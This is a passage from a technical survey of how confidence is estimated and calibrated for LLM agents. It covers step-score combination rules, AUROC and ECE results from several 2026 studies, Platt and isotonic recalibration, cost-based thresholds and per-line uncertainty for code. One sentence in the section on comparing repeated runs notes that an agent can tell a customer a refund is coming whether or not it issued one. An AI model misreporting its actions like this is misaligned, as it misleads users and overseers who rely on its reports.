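The most recent figures give little reason to think the ranking problem has gone away. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested current models as reviewers that accept or reject finished work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 92% of the correct work and 77% of the wrong work. If half the work were wrong, discarding everything it rejected would lower the error rate from 50% to about 46%. GPT-6 Astra was far stricter but barely distinguished correct work from wrong work, accepting 42% of the former and 40% of the latter.

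## Scoring a long run from its steps

If each of an agent's 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, a simple estimate of the whole run's chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the run and that steps succeed or fail independently. Neither assumption generally holds for agents.

### Why step probabilities don't multiply

An agent that issues a bad command often gets an error message and tries again. If it makes a mistake on 2% of steps and repairs half of those mistakes, each step has a 1% chance of ruining the run, and the chance that a 20-step run succeeds is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

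Steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step run in which both steps succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step. The product is 0.25, yet the run succeeds half the time. If one step instead succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 0.25 but the run never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the probability that both succeed is

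p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

so the simple product is right only when ρ is zero. In a longer run, multiplication is exact if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. Those probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps, because few runs get that far without an error.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. It comes with a planner, so they could count a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but the agent completed 20 steps without an error 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the figures are 14% and 27%.

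Dependence of this kind makes the product too low, but overconfidence usually has a larger effect in the opposite direction. If a model states 0.98 confidence at every step but is right only 95% of the time, the product for 20 steps is 0.67, while the true probability of getting them all right is 0.36 even if the steps are independent. In a test with chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over the chain. In the one condition with measurable dependence, the effect of overconfidence was about ten times that of dependence.

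Some errors also matter far more than others. After its first error on ALFWorld, the Qwen agent got back to where it had been in 60% of cases, yet only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, while the totals imply that about 78% of the other runs did. Harder games probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the error itself may not have caused the run to fail. The agent's average confidence in the action that caused the first error was 0.86, so step confidences provide little information about these errors, however they are combined.

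### Last, mean, minimum or product

The table compares the usual ways to combine step scores, first for a run of 20 steps that each score 0.98, then for the same run with one early step lowered to 0.60.

| Rule | What it assumes | All at 0.98 | One early step at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Every step must succeed, independently of the rest | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | The weakest step decides the outcome | 0.98 | 0.60 |
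| Mean | All steps matter equally | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Last step | The final confidence takes account of everything before it | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Learned model | New runs resemble the labeled ones | – | – |

The product of the step confidences falls with every step, even when nothing is wrong. One doubtful step barely lowers the mean, even though that step may have caused the run to fail. Using only the last step's confidence ignores the earlier doubt, which is dangerous unless the agent has since resolved it.

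Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the last, mean and minimum rules on the confidence agents stated at each step in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online store. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, did the same for deep research, in which an agent searches the web for the answer to a hard question. They tested five open models, ranging from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run.

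| Rule | AUROC, ALFWorld | AUROC, WebShop | AUROC, deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The first two columns are for an agent with no special handling of uncertainty. The third averages the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and Li and colleagues round its last-step figure to 0.85.

The last step's confidence ranks runs best everywhere. On ALFWorld, this may be partly because a successful run stops at the goal, while a failing agent usually wanders until the 50-step limit and so states its last confidence in the middle of a search. The minimum confidence across steps ranks runs worst but has the lowest ECE on ALFWorld, 0.26 compared with 0.31 for the last step, because taking the minimum lowers every estimate and partly offsets the agent's overconfidence.

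Zhang and colleagues also use the step confidences to steer the agent, with a dual-process method. The agent writes a confidence and a reason for its doubts with every action, and both stay in its context for later steps. If the confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, the model reflects by generating three alternatives that address those doubts, and the software picks the action with the highest combined confidence. The method raised the success rate from 64% to 74% on ALFWorld and from 29% to 43% on WebShop, and the last-step AUROC on ALFWorld rose to 0.97. However, reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so higher confidence after reflection is weak evidence that the agent has fixed the problem.

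When a run is scored from token probabilities, the rule for combining them across turns can make the score useful or misleading. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether methods designed for single answers carry over to multi-turn tool use. They ran five models on 478 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn section and from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the mean of the turns' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first turn's probability had 0.23. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum of the length-normalized probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail but 0.24 on telecom.

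Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. In 21 of them the whole 95% interval lay below 0.5, compared with about six expected by chance if every score were useless. Rules that weight each step by its situation did no better. The best of these averaged 0.43 on τ²-bench, below the 0.53 from using only the last turn's probability. A developer who wants to use token probabilities to score runs therefore has to test the rule on runs of the same agent and task.

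### Confidence halfway through a search

Confidence at the last step comes too late to save any work. Li and colleagues therefore computed AUROC at every tenth of the run, using only the information available by that point. They included only runs of at least 11 steps. Halfway through, stated confidence and four token-probability scores each had a mean AUROC of at most 0.60. At 90% of the run, all were still below 0.70. The AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85 at the end.

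Suppose a system predicts failure whenever confidence is below 0.8. Halfway through, 68% of the runs it flags go on to fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. At the end, 95% of the flagged runs are failures, but the rule catches only 46% of all failures. Mean confidence is also far too high, at 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, when only 38% of runs succeed. ECE at the end is 0.34.

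Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to search directions that the agent later abandons, since its confidence during those searches has little bearing on the final answer. In one run, the agent had to identify someone who was a headmaster between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% and then 65% confidence. It then switched to headmasters of Nobel laureates, and finally combined the clues, which led it to Francis L. Bartels and raised its confidence to 95%.

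The researchers counted such switches by searching the runs for 24 text patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". In a check against human annotations, almost every detected switch was real, but the patterns missed about a quarter of the real switches. The search found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of HLE runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per BrowseComp run.

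If switching is the cause, confidence should become informative once the agent has settled on a direction, and it did. In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and poorer confidence, so Li and colleagues also split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by difficulty:

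| Questions | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the change. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has found more evidence whether or not it changed direction. Separating the two explanations would require comparing steps equally far from the end, with and without a recent switch. The early signal was also weak on HLE, where detected switches are much rarer.

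The prompt could be another cause. In the main experiment, the agent stated its confidence that each search would retrieve relevant information, rather than its confidence in the final answer. Two other prompts asked for the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. With these, Qwen3.5-122B showed the same late jump on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh, so the wording is probably not the main cause of the jump.

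Repeated failure may be a better early warning than stated confidence. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through a run, GLM-5.1's assessment had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

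A run's step count can predict its outcome better than the agent's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model that used only the number of steps taken, and scored it at every step of every ALFWorld run. For Qwen3.5-9B, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the agent's stated chance of success. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so the agent's stated confidence was worse than chance. Step count works because a run that is still going after 40 steps is usually failing. But it gives every run the same score at a given step, so it can't help choose which of several runs to stop at step 20. On HotpotQA, where runs last about three steps, it had little value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked runs better.

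Qwen's estimates on ALFWorld also went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 points too high over the last ten. Most runs that last that long fail, and the agent didn't lower its estimates nearly enough.

### Training a score on finished runs

Instead of choosing a rule by hand, a developer can fit one to runs with known outcomes. Three of the researchers behind the dual-process method did this with token probabilities. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It reduces a run to 48 numbers of four kinds:

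- how the token probabilities change from step to step
- how much they vary within a step
- their values at the start and the end of the run
- the number of steps and the number of tokens in them

A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers x into a probability of success, σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b are fitted to the labeled runs. One version keeps all the features, and another sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero. The method was more accurate and more stable than neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs, a realistic number given the cost of each run.

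The tests used six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote code to call their tools. The table gives results for the version with fewer features on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and HLE.

| Score | SimpleQA, AUROC / ECE | GPQA, AUROC / ECE | HLE, AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.66 |
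| Token probability, last step | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| Token probability, all steps | 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.69 |
| HTC | 0.75 / 0.07 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.03 |

HTC greatly improves calibration but improves ranking only modestly, by 0.03 to 0.06 over the best of the other scores. Any method fitted to outcomes learns roughly how often the agent succeeds, and on a hard benchmark that alone removes most of the overconfidence. HTC's Brier score on HLE was 0.09, the same score a constant estimate of 10% would get if a tenth of the runs succeeded.

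A version trained on several datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods tested on GAIA, a benchmark that was not in its training data. By contrast, when Li and colleagues trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on stated confidence and four token-probability scores, none of these models beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the model's hidden states instead of its token probabilities. One of their methods, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the hidden state moves between the task, the reasoning, the action and the feedback. It summarizes these movements in 28 features, such as their average size and trend, and does not use the contents of the states. The other, the Action Representation Probe, takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of every action, averages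 these states over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression.

They tested both on tasks that give an agent at most ten turns in a Linux shell, a database or a Python interpreter. They used two Qwen2.5-Coder models and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, all small and several generations old. The table gives the average AUROC over the three.

| Method | Shell | Database | Python |
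|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| HTC | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The action probe beat HTC in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The dynamics method lost to HTC in four of the nine, and the dynamics method and HTC have the same average over all nine, 0.70. Mammen and colleagues describe both of their methods as consistently better than scores based on the output, which is nearly true of the probe but not of the dynamics method. The distance the hidden state moves thus seems to add little to the information in token probabilities. The contents of the hidden state add more, though some of this may be information about the task. The researchers trained and tested the probe on the same kinds of task, so it could learn that certain queries or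 commands tend to go with failure.

### Comparing repeated runs

Repeating a run requires a sandbox or a task without lasting effects, but no labeled examples. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and compared the new runs with the original in several ways. The simplest way is to measure the overlap between the sets of actions. If one run looks up an order, messages the customer and issues a refund, and another looks up the order, messages the customer and cancels it, they share two of four kinds of action, an overlap of 0.5. Another way is to have a second model read two full transcripts and decide whether they reach the same outcome.

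| Method | Extra compute per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The agent's model judges the finished run | One more call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs | 0.60 |
| Overlap or similarity of actions | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Same outcome, according to a second model | Three more runs and three calls | 0.69 |

These averages favor methods with many variants because they use the best-performing variant for each model and dataset. Token probabilities had at least 12 variants, actions had four, self-judgment had two and outcomes had one. Token probabilities still did poorly, and action overlap's small lead is not meaningful. The final messages are a poor basis for comparison because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" whether or not it issued a refund.

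A single self-judgment thus does about as well as three more runs, with much less computation. It is less dependable on the airline tasks, where the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 across the five models, while the outcome comparison reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. These figures are rough because there were only 50 airline tasks. Agreement between runs also predicts success poorly when an agent nearly always fails. GPT-4o mini solved 11% of the telecom tasks, where the outcome comparison had an AUROC of 0.34.

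To avoid repeating whole runs, one can resample only the next action. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks and got an AUROC of at most 0.59. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, instead train a small network to predict how far two future runs from the same point will diverge. For a state s and two independent runs with actions aₜ and aₜ′, the divergence is

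U(s, s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, aₜ′) ]

where d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If U is 0.1, two sampled next actions contradict each other at most 10% of the time, and at least 80% of the probability belongs to one group of equivalent actions. After training, the score takes one pass through the network and no further runs.

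Like the entropy of an agent's actions, this divergence doesn't measure correctness, and a harmless change in the order of steps increases it. Abichandani and colleagues used it to train agents to behave more consistently and didn't test whether it predicts failure. Relying on it is risky. On a τ²-bench task, for example, training made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model less variable, but its average progress fell from 0.38 to 0.13 because it failed more regularly.

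### Research answers and code patches

The best final-step results come from web research, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.92 in every combination of model and benchmark. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished patches on SWE-bench Pro, the ordinary prompt gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58. These results alone don't establish that agents can judge answers but not code.

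Li and colleagues' own coding results contradict this. They also tested three of their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands.

| AUROC of stated confidence | At 20% of the run | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

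The final figures for Terminal-Bench are about as good as those for research, and the early ones are better. Half of the Terminal-Bench runs contained a detected change of direction. The average was 2.1 per run, compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting effects, such as edited files, which make it harder to start over and tie the outcome more closely to the early steps. The less frequent changes of direction fit this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

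Sample size doesn't account for the poor results on patches. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks per model, and their 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 have upper bounds of 0.70 and 0.67, below all three results on Terminal-Bench. But the two studies differ in who gives the estimate. In the research and terminal experiments, the working agent rated its own run with the search results or command output still in its context. On SWE-bench Pro, a fresh copy of the model rated the finished patch with access to the repository but not to the history of failed attempts.

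How the work is checked may also matter. A research question often lists several clues, so an agent that finds a page matching all of them has good reason to be confident, and one that runs out of searches has good reason to doubt its answer. In a terminal, a command's output often shows whether it worked. But a patch has to pass hidden tests for cases the agent may never have considered, and it can look finished without handling them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies also used different models. The obvious experiment is to have the working agent rate its own SWE-bench Pro patches with its full history in view, and have a fresh reviewer rate research answers without seeing the history of the agent that produced them.

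## Turning a score into a probability and choosing a threshold by cost

A summed token likelihood, an entropy over behavioural clusters and a stated confidence of 85% are on different scales, and none reliably matches how often the agent is right. Setting a threshold based on the harm a mistake would do requires a probability. Recalibration produces one by fitting a function from scores to probabilities on a calibration set, a group of cases with known outcomes kept separate from the test cases.

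### Three ways to fit the map

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the score s as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A s + B)))

Fitting sets the slope A and the constant B to the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. The input may be the raw score or its logarithm.

With two outcomes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence by a single parameter, T, so T = 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75. It leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged and can't move a higher one below 0.5. It therefore can't correct estimates like those Gemini 3 Pro gave before attempting SWE-bench Pro tasks, which were close to 100% although most runs failed.

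Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of success never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and fits a step function to their success rates. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower success rate than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both their pooled rate.

Here are Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted to the ten tool calls from the first worked example (A = 3.82, B = −2.43):

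| Original confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right calls | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Platt | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Isotonic | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The isotonic fit has an ECE of zero on these ten calls, but it assigns a probability of 1 to any future call with a score of 0.95, based on two cases, and a probability of 0 to any call with a score of 0.4, based on one. Platt scaling is more stable but can also overfit. If every right call in a small calibration set scores higher than every wrong one, the likelihood keeps rising as A grows, and the curve approaches a step from 0 to 1.

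Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, found that Platt scaling could need more than 64 labeled cases before it helped and kept improving as the number of cases grew into the hundreds. They avoided isotonic regression because some datasets had only a few hundred examples. More flexible methods are safe with plenty of data. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, had at least 10,000 programs for each model and benchmark. On that data, histogram binning, which replaces the scores in each of 20 intervals with a value close to the observed success rate, did about as well as Platt scaling.

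### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Halving all ten confidences didn't change their ranking, and neither would any other strictly increasing map g, since s₁ > s₂ exactly when g(s₁) > g(s₂). AUROC and the curve of coverage against selective risk also stay the same. Only the threshold changes, in the table from 0.8 to 0.65 after Platt scaling. Recalibrating with such a map therefore can't fix a poor ranking.

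Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it creates ties. On the ten calls, it raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.77 by assigning the same probability to calls that were in the wrong order. This gain is unlikely to hold on new calls.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) confirms the rule for vision models. When the threshold was set to accept 80% of the development cases, Platt scaling changed no decisions in any of the 88 combinations of model and data source. When the threshold was fixed at 0.9, Platt scaling lowered selective risk from 7.9% to 5.4% on one source, because a rescaled score of 0.9 corresponded to an original score above 0.9.

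A low ECE is therefore easy to get and may be useless. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several scores for Gemma-2-2B, a small model that answered 81% of 10,705 questions correctly. Nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the hidden state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62% |
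| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15% |
| The model judges its own answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |
| 81% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0% |

Ranking the methods by ECE almost reverses their ranking by usefulness. Platt scaling cut the classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its AUROC. After rescaling, every method had an ECE of 0.02 or less, so ECE no longer distinguished the good scores from the useless ones.

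The Brier skill score avoids this trap by comparing the Brier score with that of a constant guess. If q is the overall success rate,

skill = 1 − Brier / (q (1 − q))

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the constant guess has a skill of 0, and a forecast with negative skill is worse than the constant guess. According to Spiess and colleagues, the German weather service considers 0.05 the minimum for a good forecast.

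### The threshold that costs imply

Let b be the gain from a correct action, c the loss from a wrong one and a the cost of abstaining, such as a delay or a minute of somebody's time. Acting on an output with probability p of being right has an expected value of pb − (1 − p)c. Abstaining has a value of −a. Acting is better when

pb − (1 − p)c > −a, that is, when p > (c − a) / (b + c)

Suppose a correct action gains b = 1, a wrong action loses c = 9, and abstaining loses a = 0. The agent should then act only if its probability of being correct is at least 0.9. If abstaining loses 0.5 instead, the threshold falls to 0.85. The rule that Subramani and colleagues used for tool calls sets b = 1 and a = 0.

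For a file read, c might be only 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 for interrupting a user, so the threshold is negative and the agent should read the file without asking. For a transfer with c = 99, the agent needs a probability of at least 0.985 that the transfer is correct. Alves and Vermeersch draw the same contrast between a wrong entry in a patient record and a mislabeled support ticket.

A call is only as reversible as somebody's chance of noticing the mistake. If people catch a wrong call with probability d and can then undo it at cost u, while an uncaught one costs L, then

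c = d u + (1 − d) L

Take b = 1, a = 0, u = 1 and L = 100. If the call can't be undone, the threshold is 0.99. If it can be undone and people catch 90% of mistakes in time, the threshold is still 0.92, and if they catch 99%, it falls to 0.67. A backup therefore hardly justifies a lower threshold if nobody catches mistakes in time to use it.

The formula works only with calibrated probabilities. With a threshold of 0.85, four of the ten calls pass on their original confidences, and one of the four is wrong. With b = 1, c = 9 and a = 0.5, the three correct calls, one wrong call and six abstentions total 3 − 9 − 3 = −9. After Platt scaling, no call reaches 0.85, so the agent abstains on all ten and the total is −5.

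The decision depends on calibration near the threshold, and an average over all scores can hide calibration errors there. Calibration near the threshold is also hard to check when the threshold is high. If accepted calls are 99% accurate, a sample of 100 will contain one error on average. If they are 98% accurate, it will contain two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Some methods therefore choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee.

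### Line completion, functions and repairs

Spiess and colleagues tested three models that are now history: GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B. Across line completion, function synthesis and program repair, the ECE of scores based on token probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. When GPT-3.5's average token probability for a completed line was above 90%, only 52% of the lines passed the tests. These are some of its results:

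| Task (success rate) | Token probabilities | ECE, raw | Skill, raw | Skill after Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion (33%) | Product | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| | Average | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Functions, HumanEval (65%) | Product | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| | Average | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Repair, Defects4J (19%) | Product | 0.28 | −0.63 | −0.05 |
| | Average | 0.73 | −3.39 | −0.03 |

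The product of token probabilities is poorly calibrated on HumanEval because it shrinks with length, but after Platt scaling it is the best score there. On repairs, neither score beats a constant guess. Rescaling cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.03 on average across all models, tasks and scores, but some of that drop comes from uninformative scores, which rescaling moves to the base rate.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, suggest that repairs are harder because most of their tokens are trivial to predict and their correctness depends on a few edits, so a score for the whole sequence dilutes the evidence from those edits. In their tests on 14 models, the lowest token probability was the best-calibrated score for fixing bugs, fixing vulnerabilities and carrying out review comments.

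Spiess and colleagues got inconsistent results from reflective prompts, which ask the model to judge its own code. GPT-3.5's probability for "True" had an ECE of 0.04 on Defects4J and 0.37 on HumanEval. Platt scaling raised the skill of a normalized version to 0.14 on HumanEval but left it at 0 on line completion. Confidence stated in words or digits had almost no skill on any task, even after rescaling. Line completion improved when the prompt included five earlier completions similar to the new one, each with its outcome. Skill then reached 0.15 after rescaling, compared with 0 when the examples were random. Past outcomes can therefore be more useful as examples in the prompt than as data for fitting a curve.

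A fitted map may also fail on a different task. When Spiess and colleagues applied a fit for the product from line completion to function synthesis, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Moving GPT-3.5's fit for "True" between the two function-synthesis datasets reduced skill only from 0.14 to 0.12.

A threshold may not give the same accuracy on new questions, even if the score still ranks answers well. On six new sets of questions, the classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained still had an AUROC of 0.83, but the accuracy of the answers it accepted at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 95% to 88%. Gemma answered only 65% of these questions correctly. That lower success rate alone would have reduced accuracy to about 89% if the score had separated right from wrong answers exactly as before. But recall also fell, so the scores themselves had shifted. With a new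 threshold chosen for 95% accuracy, coverage was 21%, a third of what it had been.

### Secure code and working code

A program can pass its tests and still have a security vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) asked three models for separate probabilities that a program works and that it is secure. The programs came from 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular vulnerability. A program counted as secure if it passed the functional tests and withstood an exploit.

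| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 36% | 54% | 14% |
| Secure programs | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| ECE, "it works" | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| ECE, "it is secure" | 0.41–0.46 | 0.16–0.25 | 0.24–0.41 |
| ECE, "it is secure", working programs only | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The paper has two sets of averages for security, and the ranges cover both. On either set, the models were further off about whether code works than about whether it is secure. Siddiq and colleagues argue that this is because vulnerabilities are visible in the code, whereas failures often depend on hidden runtime conditions. A simpler explanation is that the models gave lower confidence for security. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was over 90% for working code and a little over 50% for secure code. The lower average is closer to the low success rate, whether or not the model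 can tell secure programs from insecure ones.

Part of the calibration error for security also comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring. The researchers told the model to assume that the code passes the functional tests, but they counted code that fails them as insecure, so even a perfect answer to the prompt would look overconfident. Restricting the comparison to programs that pass the tests removes this mismatch and lowers ECE by 31% to 39%.

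The remaining overconfidence is still dangerous. About 34% of all GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure despite a stated security confidence of at least 0.8. Only 14% of all programs were secure, so even if every secure program also scored at least 0.8, at least 71% of the programs with that confidence were insecure. The paper's discussion understates this error rate by reporting it as 34%.

Siddiq and colleagues also report an ECE of zero for one score, the share of 20 sampled programs that pass the real security tests. This score is calibrated by construction because it is the base rate for each task, and computing it requires running the tests whose result it should predict.

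On 125 tasks that require patching a known vulnerability in a real repository, security ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73. Some of this error comes from patches that didn't build, which count as insecure. Among patches that built, ECE was still about 0.5 for all three models.

### Separate maps for different kinds of problem

A single map from scores to probabilities can be calibrated overall but wrong for each kind of program. For example, an agent might assign a confidence of 0.8 to equally many Python and Rust programs, of which 95% of the Python programs and 65% of the Rust programs are right. The confidence then matches the overall accuracy of 80%, but it is too low for Python and too high for Rust. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap.

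Campos and colleagues grouped programs by complexity, length and programming language. Their most reliable multicalibration method repeatedly finds the group and score range with the largest error, fits a two-parameter correction there, and stops when results on held-out data no longer improve. The table shows the typical gap between confidence and success rate for Qwen3-Coder-30B on McEval, a benchmark with 40 programming languages. Its figures are the square roots of the squared errors reported in the paper.

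| Group | Raw | One Platt fit | Grouped fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| High complexity | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Python | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Lua | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

After Platt scaling, the confidence for a Rust program was still typically off by 50 percentage points. The grouped method had higher skill than Platt scaling in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder on McEval, skill rose from 0.16 to 0.32. Programming language was the most useful single grouping, and complexity was the least useful.

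Using a separate map for each group can also improve the ranking, which a single increasing map can't. Each map preserves the order within its group, but a Rust program with a score of 0.9 may get a lower probability than a Python program with a score of 0.7.

The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, where skill rose from 0.19 to 0.76, but this model failed mainly by producing no executable code. Grouping by the length of the extracted code probably detects these cases, and so would a check for an empty file. Small groups also make overfitting more likely. A related method that corrects narrow bins without the held-out check did worse than plain Platt scaling in seven of the eight combinations.

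Lin, Liu and colleagues automatically cluster similar code revisions and fit a Platt curve to each cluster. This helped most with review comments and less with bug and vulnerability repair. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* covers more than 24 million interactions in code editors and reports that a general Platt fit did not consistently make confidence more useful, but a separate fit for each developer could if there was enough data on that developer. The outcome in that study was whether the developer accepted a suggestion, which depends on taste as well as correctness.

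### Marking doubtful lines

A probability for a whole program doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. An early method, *R-U-SURE?* (2023), samples 31 completions and uses them to mark the parts of a suggestion that the user is likely to edit. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, instead give each line a probability of being right. To get labels, they had o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 repair programs that failed their tests, and kept the smallest change that made each program pass. The lines that changed count as wrong. These are the results for code written by GPT-4o:

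| Score for a line | AUROC | Skill, raw | Skill after Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with other samples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence per line | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Probe on a 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Probe on a 7B model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The probes are small classifiers that take as input the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder models as those models process GPT-4o's finished code, so they don't need access to GPT-4o. A model with half a billion parameters was enough to get useful probabilities for code written by the much larger GPT-4o.

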